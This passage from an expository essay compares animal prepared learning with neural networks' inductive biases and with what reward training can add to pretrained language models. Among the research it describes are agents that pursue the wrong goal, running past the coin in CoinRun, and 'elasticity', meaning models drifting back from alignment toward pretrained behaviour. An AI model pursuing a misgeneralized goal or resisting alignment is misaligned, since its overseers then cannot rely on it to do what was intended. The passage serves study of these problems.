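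A third explanation is that primates readily notice certain shapes and so learn more about them whenever something important follows, without any special link between those shapes and fear. Öhman and his colleagues found that people spot a snake or spider among flowers and mushrooms faster than a flower or mushroom among snakes and spiders. People also find an angry face among friendly ones faster than a friendly face among angry ones, even in drawings that arrange the same simple features differently. *Resistance to Extinction of Fear-Relevant Stimuli* (Lovibond and colleagues, 1993) examines a related possibility, selective sensitisation, in which a threatening situation brings out an existing fear of snakes.

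Attention alone cannot explain why toy snakes lost their advantage when they signalled food. But attention might increase only when the animal is frightened, and Öhman and Mineka accept that this could be how evolution makes fear learning fast. That leaves quite a narrow disagreement, similar to Rescorla and Holland's objection to the taste experiments, but nobody studying prepared fear seems to have tested it as thoroughly as Miller and Domjan did with rats.

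### Compared with taste aversion

A rat that has been ill once after drinking saccharin may refuse it almost completely. The human experiments on snakes and spiders measure small changes in sweating, and outside Öhman's laboratory the effect accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation. The effect is smaller partly because researchers cannot ethically frighten volunteers as severely as they can sicken a rat. Sweating also reflects attention and excitement, not only fear. Cook, Hodes and Lang found that heart rate rose at pictures of snakes that signalled shock and fell at harmless ones, which suggests defence in the first case and interest in the second. Few of the other experiments measured heart rate.

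Experimenters could also test rats at a day old, but adult volunteers have had decades of stories, films and warnings about snakes. Öhman and Mineka describe the comparisons between ancient and modern dangers in humans as "suggestive but not conclusive in their own right", and rely on the evidence from monkeys to complete the argument.

The monkey experiments come closest to the standard of the taste experiments, because the fear was strong, the monkeys' upbringing was known, and food was tested as a second consequence. But they came from one research group, and the monkeys learned flowers as signals for food only as well as they learned snakes. A full crossover would have required them to learn flowers better. Cook and Mineka suggested testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, which should learn to fear a snake no faster than a flower. They also suggested testing monkeys with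 turtles, which are reptiles but have never hunted monkeys. If monkeys learned to fear turtles as easily as snakes, the bias would be towards a reptile's appearance rather than an ancestral danger.

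## Inductive bias: what neural networks learn most readily

Neural networks also have an inductive bias, meaning that they learn some rules far more readily than others, even when the rules fit the training data equally well. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) define the term more broadly, as the factors that determine how a learner generalises beyond its experience.

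Every learner needs such a bias. Suppose a learner has seen a red circle, for which the right answer was yes, and a blue square, for which it was no. Four rules fit both examples:

| Rule | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | yes | no | yes | no |
| Circles | yes | no | no | yes |
| Only red circles | yes | no | no | no |
| Everything except blue squares | yes | no | yes | yes |

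Two rules give yes for the red square and two give no, and the rules are split equally on the blue circle too. A learner with no preference among the rules can only guess. More examples don't remove the problem. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible objects, and after a learner has seen 1,000 of them, about 17 million rules (2²⁴) still fit. For each of the 24 unseen objects, exactly half of those rules give yes. To do better than chance, the learner has to favour some kinds of rule, such as those that depend on only one feature.

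### Where the bias comes from

Part of a network's bias comes from its architecture, the way its units are connected. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a BagNet, an image network that can only add up evidence from small patches of a picture. With patches nine pixels wide, its top five guesses included the right label for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs. They then trained and tested it on photographs in which a program had replaced the textures with those of random paintings, and the figure fell to 10 per cent. ResNet-50, a network without the patch restriction, scored 93 per cent on the ordinary photographs and 79 per cent on the altered ones.

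A network's starting weights also affect how readily it learns. McCoy and Griffiths trained two networks with the same architecture and procedure on small artificial languages. One started from random weights, and the other from weights tuned beforehand on many other artificial languages. The tuned network learned from nearly as few examples as a program designed for the task, while the random one needed about ten times as many. Researchers can also evolve the starting weights, as Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) did in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*.

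The training algorithm and its objective are a third source. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes networks that learned to turn statements into questions by a rule about word order. Such a rule might move the first "is" to the front, which turns "the dog that is barking is hungry" into the ungrammatical "is the dog that barking is hungry". Language models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Several optimisers failed in the same way on one task but responded differently to changes in training on another.

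The order of the training data can also create a bias. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks that saw a highly predictive texture early in training often failed later when the texture and the object indicated different answers. Degrading the texture did not reliably help if it still predicted the answer. Making it less predictive helped, but later training on data full of the texture shortcut quickly undid the benefit.

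### Hard limits and soft preferences

No setting of the BagNet's weights lets it relate an animal's ears to its tail if they lie in different patches, so training cannot teach it a rule that depends on that relation. ResNet-50 can represent rules about both texture and overall shape, and its bias only affects which it learns first. On Seligman's scale, a soft preference like ResNet-50's makes a rule more or less prepared, while a hard limit like the BagNet's makes it impossible to learn.

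Futrell and Mahowald argue that in large networks, hard limits on what can be learned matter less than soft preferences within those limits. They say this surprised even specialists in the theory of learning. The linguists Rawski and Heinz had objected that every learner has a hard limit, since it can only consider rules that a computer could carry out. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but consider it trivial, because a limit shared by all possible learners doesn't explain what a particular one learns.

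Some evidence about what neural networks learn most readily comes from "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages are thought to follow. In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained language models on several impossible variants of English. Every variant was harder for the models to learn than English, which suggests a graded bias toward the real language. The comparison with people is less clear, because volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

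### Texture against shape

Many experiments on networks resemble the first half of Garcia and Koelling's experiment. Two cues appear together during training, and the experimenter then separates them to find out which one the network learned.

The best-known example is the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They tested four convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which a cat nearly always has both the shape and the fur of a cat. For the test, the researchers made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either cue, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17 to 43 per cent for the other three networks.

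Training could change the preference for texture. After Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the photographs with painted textures, where texture no longer predicted the right answer, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The original preference must therefore have depended partly on the training data.

Work since 2025 has cast doubt on how well the test measures even that preference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking icons showing outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that 86 networks chose the shape substantially more often when experimenters removed the texture from the background.

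The usual score also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, let networks choose from all their labels and found that they named the shape in only 4 per cent of the mixed images and the texture in 21 per cent. A network that named the shape in 16 per cent and the texture in 84 per cent would get the same score, though it recognises far more.

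Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary pictures. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the outlines of an object's parts.

Shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing, though. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, measured how much each kind of distortion reduced the differences between categories, and compared distortions that did equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from bending the picture, which disrupts shape. But they measured the damage with a fixed set of hand-designed features, so the comparison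 is fair only if those features are equally sensitive to lost shape and lost texture. They also used bending instead of shuffling, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the cue that determines a network's answer when two cues conflict from the cue the network needs for ordinary pictures. They add that a network may still represent shape internally when texture determines its answer. The equivalent in an animal would be learning something but not expressing it in behavior.

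The dispute has lasted because researchers have no agreed scale for comparing amounts of shape and texture. Garcia and Koelling did not need such a scale for taste and noise, because they could compare how well each cue was learned under two different consequences.

### Simple cues and shortcuts

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn the simplest adequate rule. It is called shortcut learning when that rule works on the training data but fails elsewhere. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) is an early demonstration. A network could classify pictures by a simple pattern or by more abstract symbols, and it used the pattern when both were equally reliable. Networks that had only the symbols needed many more passes through the data, so the network had used the cue that could be learned faster. When the experimenters made the pattern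 misleading in some pictures, the network began to use the symbols as well.

A very small network shows how an easy cue can crowd out a harder one. Suppose the network multiplies each of two cues by a weight and adds the results to make a prediction. The cues always appear together, with strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes weight *i* by

*η* × *e* × *s*ᵢ

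where *e* is the remaining error and *η* sets the size of the step. The two weights share the same *η* and *e*, so they always stay in the ratio *s*₁ to *s*₂. When the error reaches zero, the first cue accounts for this fraction of the prediction:

*s*₁² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

A cue twice as strong as its rival therefore ends up contributing 80 per cent of the prediction, and a cue three times as strong contributes 90 per cent. Learning about the strong cue removes most of the error before the network has learned much about the weak one. The result resembles overshadowing in animals. In larger networks, researchers call a similar process gradient starvation.

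Language models take shortcuts too. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a model trained on 8,000 multiple-choice questions in which a marker always accompanied the right answer. Preference training paired each right answer, as the better choice, with a random wrong one. When the marker was then placed on a wrong answer, that answer's letter often got the highest score, although training had only ever favoured correct answers. The experiment measured the model's immediate scores for each letter, not the answers it would have written out.

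### The coin at the end of the level

The same problem occurs when training uses reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put it in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

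Success rates alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with random placement, but the coin often lay on the agent's route. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

These experiments do not show reward failing to strengthen a behaviour, because going right and going to the coin earned exactly the same reward in every training level. Reward could not favour either one, so the agent's inductive bias determined which it learned. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when the two were separated by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level produced agents that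 could find a coin anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many such levels an agent needs. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the possible reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The mouse learned to go to the cheese reliably only when about 10 per cent of mazes had it elsewhere. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

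Abdel Sadek and colleagues then concentrated training on mazes where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. This reduced the proportion needed in the corner task to 1 per cent or less. The method worked less well in a game with keys and chests, where one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

In such experiments, an agent's preference may not be based on the features that a person would name. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) noticed that the agent received a shrunken picture in which lines vanished about half the time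 and gems a fifth of the time. When they made both objects easy to see, most agents still chose the gem.

They then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents chose the line. A digital picture stores red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow is red plus green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents had learned to detect the yellow line mainly through either the red or the green channel, so an agent that used the green channel would go to a green line. Which channel an agent used depended on the random seed, which set its starting weights and its training levels. The apparent general preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice between channels.

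### The crossover test

In all these experiments, one cue beats another for a single kind of outcome. That resembles cue salience, the tendency of animals to learn more about a strong or noticeable cue whatever follows it. The crossover test asks for more. The favoured cue must change when the consequence changes, as it did for rats made ill or shocked. **No published experiment appears to have shown such a crossover in a neural network.**

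The small network described above cannot produce a crossover. If it has two outputs, one predicting illness and one predicting shock, each with its own weights starting at zero, the fraction each cue contributes depends only on *s*₁ and *s*₂, so the stronger cue contributes more to both outputs. To get a crossover, the network would have to start with unequal weights between particular cues and particular outputs, or adjust some of those weights faster than others. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) makes a similar point about brains. Either only certain neurons can form the connection, or the synapse must somehow distinguish the inputs it should ignore, and researchers had not studied either possibility systematically. Pretraining could leave a large network with unequal connections of this kind, so the argument does not rule out a crossover there.

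Reward training is harder to compare with animal learning because a network's reward is a number. It can vary only in size and sign, whereas illness and shock are different kinds of outcome. The network's response can still vary in kind, so the best animal comparison may be the dogs working for food, whose required response determined whether they learned a sound's type or its location.

Burgert and colleagues trained separate networks with the same architecture on different kinds of images. The networks relied most on shape in everyday photographs, on colour in medical images and on texture in aerial and satellite images. This does not show preparedness, though it looks a little like a crossover, because different cues are useful in different kinds of images. Colour, for example, is more useful for diagnosing some diseases than for recognising a chair. Similarly, a rat would not show preparedness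 if it learned about taste in one environment and light in another because each was the only reliable cue there.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) came closer. The researchers gave versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, 16 labelled examples in a prompt. In one task, the labels could depend on whether one sentence followed logically from another, or on a second cue such as the genre of the text. Both cues fitted all 16 examples, so the researchers then tested the model on cases where the cues implied different labels. The table shows how often one version of GPT-3 followed the second cue, first with the labels 0 and 1 and then with label words that named that cue, such as "short" and "long" for length.

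| Second cue | Labels 0 and 1 | Labels naming the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 39.5% | 97.7% |
| Length | 27.3% | 22.8% |
| Negation | 34.7% | 33.8% |
| Words shared by the two sentences | 39.2% | 36.0% |

For genre, changing only the labels reversed which cue the model followed. Both cues were equally reliable throughout, so a difference in usefulness cannot explain this result, though it can explain the one for the medical images. Changing the label words had no such effect for length or shared words, which also fits the idea that pretraining links some cues to some responses.

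But a label that names the genre is close to an instruction to sort by genre, whereas a rat that feels sick has been given no instruction to attend to taste. The model also picked up the task from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights. The experiment therefore shows that a label can change how a trained model interprets examples, but not that training attaches some cues more easily to some responses than to others.

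Researchers have looked for other conditioning effects in networks. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) studies blocking, in which a cue that already predicts an outcome prevents learning about a second cue presented with it, and finds that the effect persists through training in small networks. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) examines how linking two items changes a model's internal representations of them, depending on how similar they were beforehand.

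A crossover experiment would not be hard to run on a language model. An experimenter could write prompts that are both rude and about chemicals, and mix them with prompts that are neither. The experimenter would reward one copy of a pretrained model for refusing the first kind and another copy for apologising, then test both on prompts with only one of the two cues. If pretraining works like preparedness, the first copy should mostly refuse polite questions about chemicals, and the second should mostly apologise in reply to rude questions about other topics. The experimenter would also have to train other copies on each cue alone, to check that the model can learn all four pairings of cue and response. Refusals and apologies would need to be measured before any reward, because a model that already refuses questions about chemicals might show the same pattern without learning anything from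 the training.

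## What reward can add to a pretrained model

In the experiments with cats, coins and cheese, researchers chose the training data, and the network's inductive bias affected what it learned from that data. A language model trained with reward produces much of its own training data. The training program can only score answers sampled from the model, so reward cannot directly make an answer more likely if it is never sampled.

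If the right answer to a problem has a probability of one in a million, the chance that 10,000 samples include it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. Otherwise all the samples are wrong, and a widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), learns nothing from them. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every answer in the group scores zero, the average is zero too. No answer is then better or worse than average, so the reward does not change the weights.

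An answer can still become more probable without being sampled, because the same weights produce every answer. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right a quarter of the time, the whole solution has a probability of 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 0.9, the probability of the ten-step solution rises to about 35 per cent, even though training never rewarded one. Real steps are not independent, but this is roughly how starting with easier problems helps.

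### How far a penalty lets the model move

The penalty for moving away from the starting model can be a limit too. Let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of producing output *y*, and π(*y*) the trained model's. The usual penalty is a number β times the average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's outputs. This average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

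π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

If one output earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the formula multiplies the odds of that output by e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor, to about 485 million. If an output starts at one in a million, its odds become 0.022 to 1 when β is 0.1, a probability of about 2 per cent, and 485 to 1 when β is 0.05, a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

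| Starting probability of the rewarded output | Chance of sampling it at least once in 10,000 tries | Best probability, β = 0.1 | Best probability, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | over 99.9% | 95.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | 0.002% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An output whose starting probability is exactly zero stays at zero whatever reward it would earn, and this limit comes from the starting model alone. For the one-in-a-million output, the penalty is a limit when β is 0.1, because even a program that could try every possible output would raise this one's probability to only about 2 per cent. When β is 0.05, the penalty would allow 99.8 per cent, but a program that draws 10,000 samples will probably never find the output, so the limit is the sampling budget.

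Exact zeros are rare in practice because a language model gives every token some probability, though sampling programs often exclude the least likely tokens. GRPO also rescales its rewards, so its β is not quite the β in the formula.

### One try or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it use its existing ability more reliably. They compared models before and after reward training on pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. They tested mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For programming and pictures, the starting models had already had some post-training. The reward-trained models did better with one try, but the starting models caught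 up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them.

In one series of experiments, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Other problems, 1 try | Other problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
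| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two measures can move in opposite directions because the score with one try is the model's average chance of solving a problem, while the score with 256 tries is the share of problems it solves at least once. A model with a 1 per cent chance on every problem scores 1 per cent with one try and 92 per cent with 256. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half scores 50 per cent on both.

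Yue and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it cannot have limited these models. When they added a very small one (β = 0.001), performance on one try stayed about the same, but performance on 128 tries was much lower. That is odd, because the penalty ought to preserve what the starting model could do.

Given many tries at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American maths contest, a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19. Its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. They suggest that pretraining steers the model towards sensible answers, without which it would almost never earn a reward, but also keeps it from exploring anything very different.

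Their results are good evidence that this training did not enlarge the set of problems the models could solve. Their evidence that the reasoning itself was already in the base model is weaker. The base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, but they measured this for only two problems.

### The replies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a base model often gets the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that allowing it hundreds of tries makes this more likely. They had another language model check the reasoning, and counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests at every number of tries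 up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two other sets of maths problems and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

The model that judged the reasoning had only 8 billion weights and sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts, so Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses, by reading the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions. The model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it got right. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of that result, though they may explain more of the results on AIME, because its answers are whole numbers.

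Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics, and lucky guesses are a poor explanation for it in programming, because few programs pass a full set of tests by accident. But *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports the opposite on a newer version of one of their programming tests, where a 7B model stayed about 10 per cent ahead of its starting model at every number of tries from 1 to 1,024. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a trained version of Mistral-Small-24B kept a lead of 13 to 30 points up to 128 tries. Whether a trained model keeps its lead seems to depend on the model, the training recipe and how researchers count successes.

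Another reply was that the earlier training runs had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that a model given prolonged reward training can solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged that performance fell somewhat when models had many tries. The table above shows that more training is not enough by itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives a starker example. Going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised success on one try only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues counted individual problems and found that more lost a verified solution after reward training than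 gained one.

Later work reports wider gains. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better with two tries than its starting model did with sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reward directly to partly pretrained models improved their results with both 1 and 32 tries. Neither result settles the dispute, because the starting models may still catch up if given more tries.

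No number of failed tries can completely rule out that a base model is able to solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of success on each try will almost certainly fail 1,024 times in a row, and a researcher would then record the problem as beyond it. If reward training raises that chance to one in two, a sceptic can say that the ability was there all along, even though it is new to anyone using the model.

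### Building new procedures from old steps

The clearest evidence that reward can create something new comes from tasks where researchers know exactly what the model learned beforehand. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The network then had to reduce a longer string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens. It earned a reward only if its steps were in the right format and the final letter was correct. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens.

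The pretrained network solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each, but after reward training it solved some of them within 16 tries. It had learned to merge rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check that these shortcuts were valid and had not been in the pretraining data.

This is consistent with the sampling limit. Most of the problems used for reward training were short enough to solve rule by rule, and none was as hard as the 32, so the network could earn rewards while it developed the shortcuts that later let it solve the hardest problems. Pretraining also mattered. A comparison network whose pretraining included about as many shortening steps, but fewer in succession, developed far fewer shortcuts.

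Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reward training, the model rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards it solved 57 of 160 within 16 tries. Training had never required one kind of shortcut, but the model used it correctly in seven of the nine circuits where it applied. Both tasks are artificial, and the token limit was set to favor shortcuts. Still, in these cases reward clearly did more than make solutions the model already had more frequent.

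Reward can also teach a model when to use each method it has already learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result, each suited to one kind of puzzle. A model that had learned both chose between them at random until reward training on longer puzzles raised its accuracy from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent, mostly by teaching it to match the method to the puzzle. A model that had learned only the forward method did not discover the backward one through reward training, and its accuracy went from 57.0 to 58.3 per cent.

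### When two skills become one

Researchers got conflicting results when they taught a model two skills separately and then rewarded it for combining them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learned through reward to combine functions they had been taught one at a time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no improvement on combined problems unless the model had already practised simpler combinations.

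*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models carried out each operation almost perfectly. Some versions also practised on 100 or 300 problems that combined the two. Qu then rewarded every version for solving combined problems and tested it on new ones. The table shows success on one try before and after reward training.

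| Combined problems practised first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without practice, none of the three models had solved any test problem in 64 tries, yet Gemma improved and the other two did not. Before reward training began, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 samples. Qu found this explanation for Gemma's improvement only afterwards, and it rests on one model, but it is what we would expect from the sampling limit. Perhaps Yuan's models occasionally produced the combination by chance and Krishnamurthy's never did.

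Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, concluded that reward produces new combinations only if the model has first mastered each component skill. Qu's results suggest that the requirement is weaker, and that occasionally solving the whole problem matters more than mastering each skill in isolation. The training data for some of Qu's models included the second operation only within 300 combined problems, and these models almost always failed at that operation alone. Reward still raised their success on combined problems from under 1 per cent to between 17 and 40 per cent.

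Rewarding the combination of skills itself also helps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that rewarding separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, while rewarding combined tasks usually preserved or improved performance on both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), including two-part problems in reward training raised a 4B model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent.

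### Supplying the first success

If a model never succeeds, a developer can train it on successful solutions from another source. Cai and colleagues gave a model 256 tries at each problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and they trained the model on the solutions before continuing with GRPO, repeating the process for three rounds. Averaged over five models and three maths tests, ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. The gain came partly from the teacher, so it does not show that reward alone can produce an improvement this large.

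Yue and colleagues had likewise found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raised success at every number of tries. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports a related difference in attention heads, the network components that bring information from one part of a text to another. Training on written solutions brought many new heads into use, and most remained in use. GRPO brought in fewer and dropped many of them as the reward rose and fell.

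Another method is to put worked examples in the training prompts and gradually remove them. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Q, a programming language that is rare in pretraining data. Their starting model solved none of the test problems, and ordinary GRPO raised this to 5.0 per cent, mostly teaching the model to write valid Q that did the wrong thing. When half of the prompts began with two examples at the start of training, and this share fell to zero by the end, the model solved 26.3 per cent without any examples in the test. With a different algorithm, the method made a model worse at two of five kinds of puzzle.

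Reward for one task can also make successes at another too rare to sample. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths and tested how well it followed instructions on matters such as length and format. Its instruction-following success on one try rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts it got right at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. When they rewarded instruction-following instead, the models increasingly began their maths answers with the result rather than working step by step, and solved fewer problems. Changing only how an answer began changed how often the model solved the problem. Much of the loss therefore occurred because the models seldom began their answers in a way that used an ability they still had.

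### Rats that freeze and raccoons that rub

An output that a training program never samples resembles a contraprepared response. The best match is Bolles's rat, which freezes beside its lever, so pressing can seldom be reinforced. Shettleworth's hamsters are a worse match, because they already washed their faces and food still did little to increase the washing. None of the experiments on sampling limits shows the equivalent in a language model, which would be an output that the program samples and rewards often without making it more probable.

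Instinctive drift is a different limit. The Brelands' raccoon and pigs had already performed the rewarded act and been fed for it, so a shortage of successes cannot explain their later failure. A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not explain it either. The penalty could keep a model from ever performing perfectly, but the best policy stays the same as long as the reward and the penalty's weight β do, so there is no reason for performance to rise and then collapse. A model that drifted as the pigs did would produce the rewarded output often, then less and less as the same training continued.

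## Do trained models drift back to their pretraining?

Several research groups report that language models move back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. This would meet the Brelands' standard for instinctive drift only if a pretraining habit replaced a response that still earned the same reward, and the model received less reward as a result.

The basic mathematics of reward training gives no reason to expect this. Suppose a training program works out how much a small increase in each weight would raise the average reward. Call these slopes *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on. The program then changes each weight by its slope times a small number η, and the average reward changes by about

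η(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + …)

which cannot be negative. Real programs estimate the slopes from a limited number of samples and take larger steps than the formula assumes, so reward can fall in practice. But there is no obvious reason why such errors should favour habits from pretraining. In the leading explanation of the pigs, Pavlovian learning strengthens rooting whether or not rooting pays. Ordinary reward training has no second learning process of this kind.

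### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour during further training. Its two parts are resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the speed at which a trained model returns to that behaviour when later training opposes the earlier training.

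Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token takes one bit to store if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the probability is 1/1,024, so text that the model predicts well takes less space. They imagine one model compressing three sets of text together: a huge pretraining set, a much smaller set from alignment training (which teaches the model to behave as its developers intend), and a new set that is smaller still. The model has limited capacity, and most of the text it has to fit is from pretraining. Under an assumption about how the text is distributed, they prove that as the new set grows, the model's fit to each older set changes roughly in inverse proportion to that set's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times the size of the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set changes about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the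 pretraining set. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes that the model learns all three sets at once, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Developers train in stages, and the later stages mostly leave out the pretraining text, which can then affect the model only through the changes it already made to the weights.

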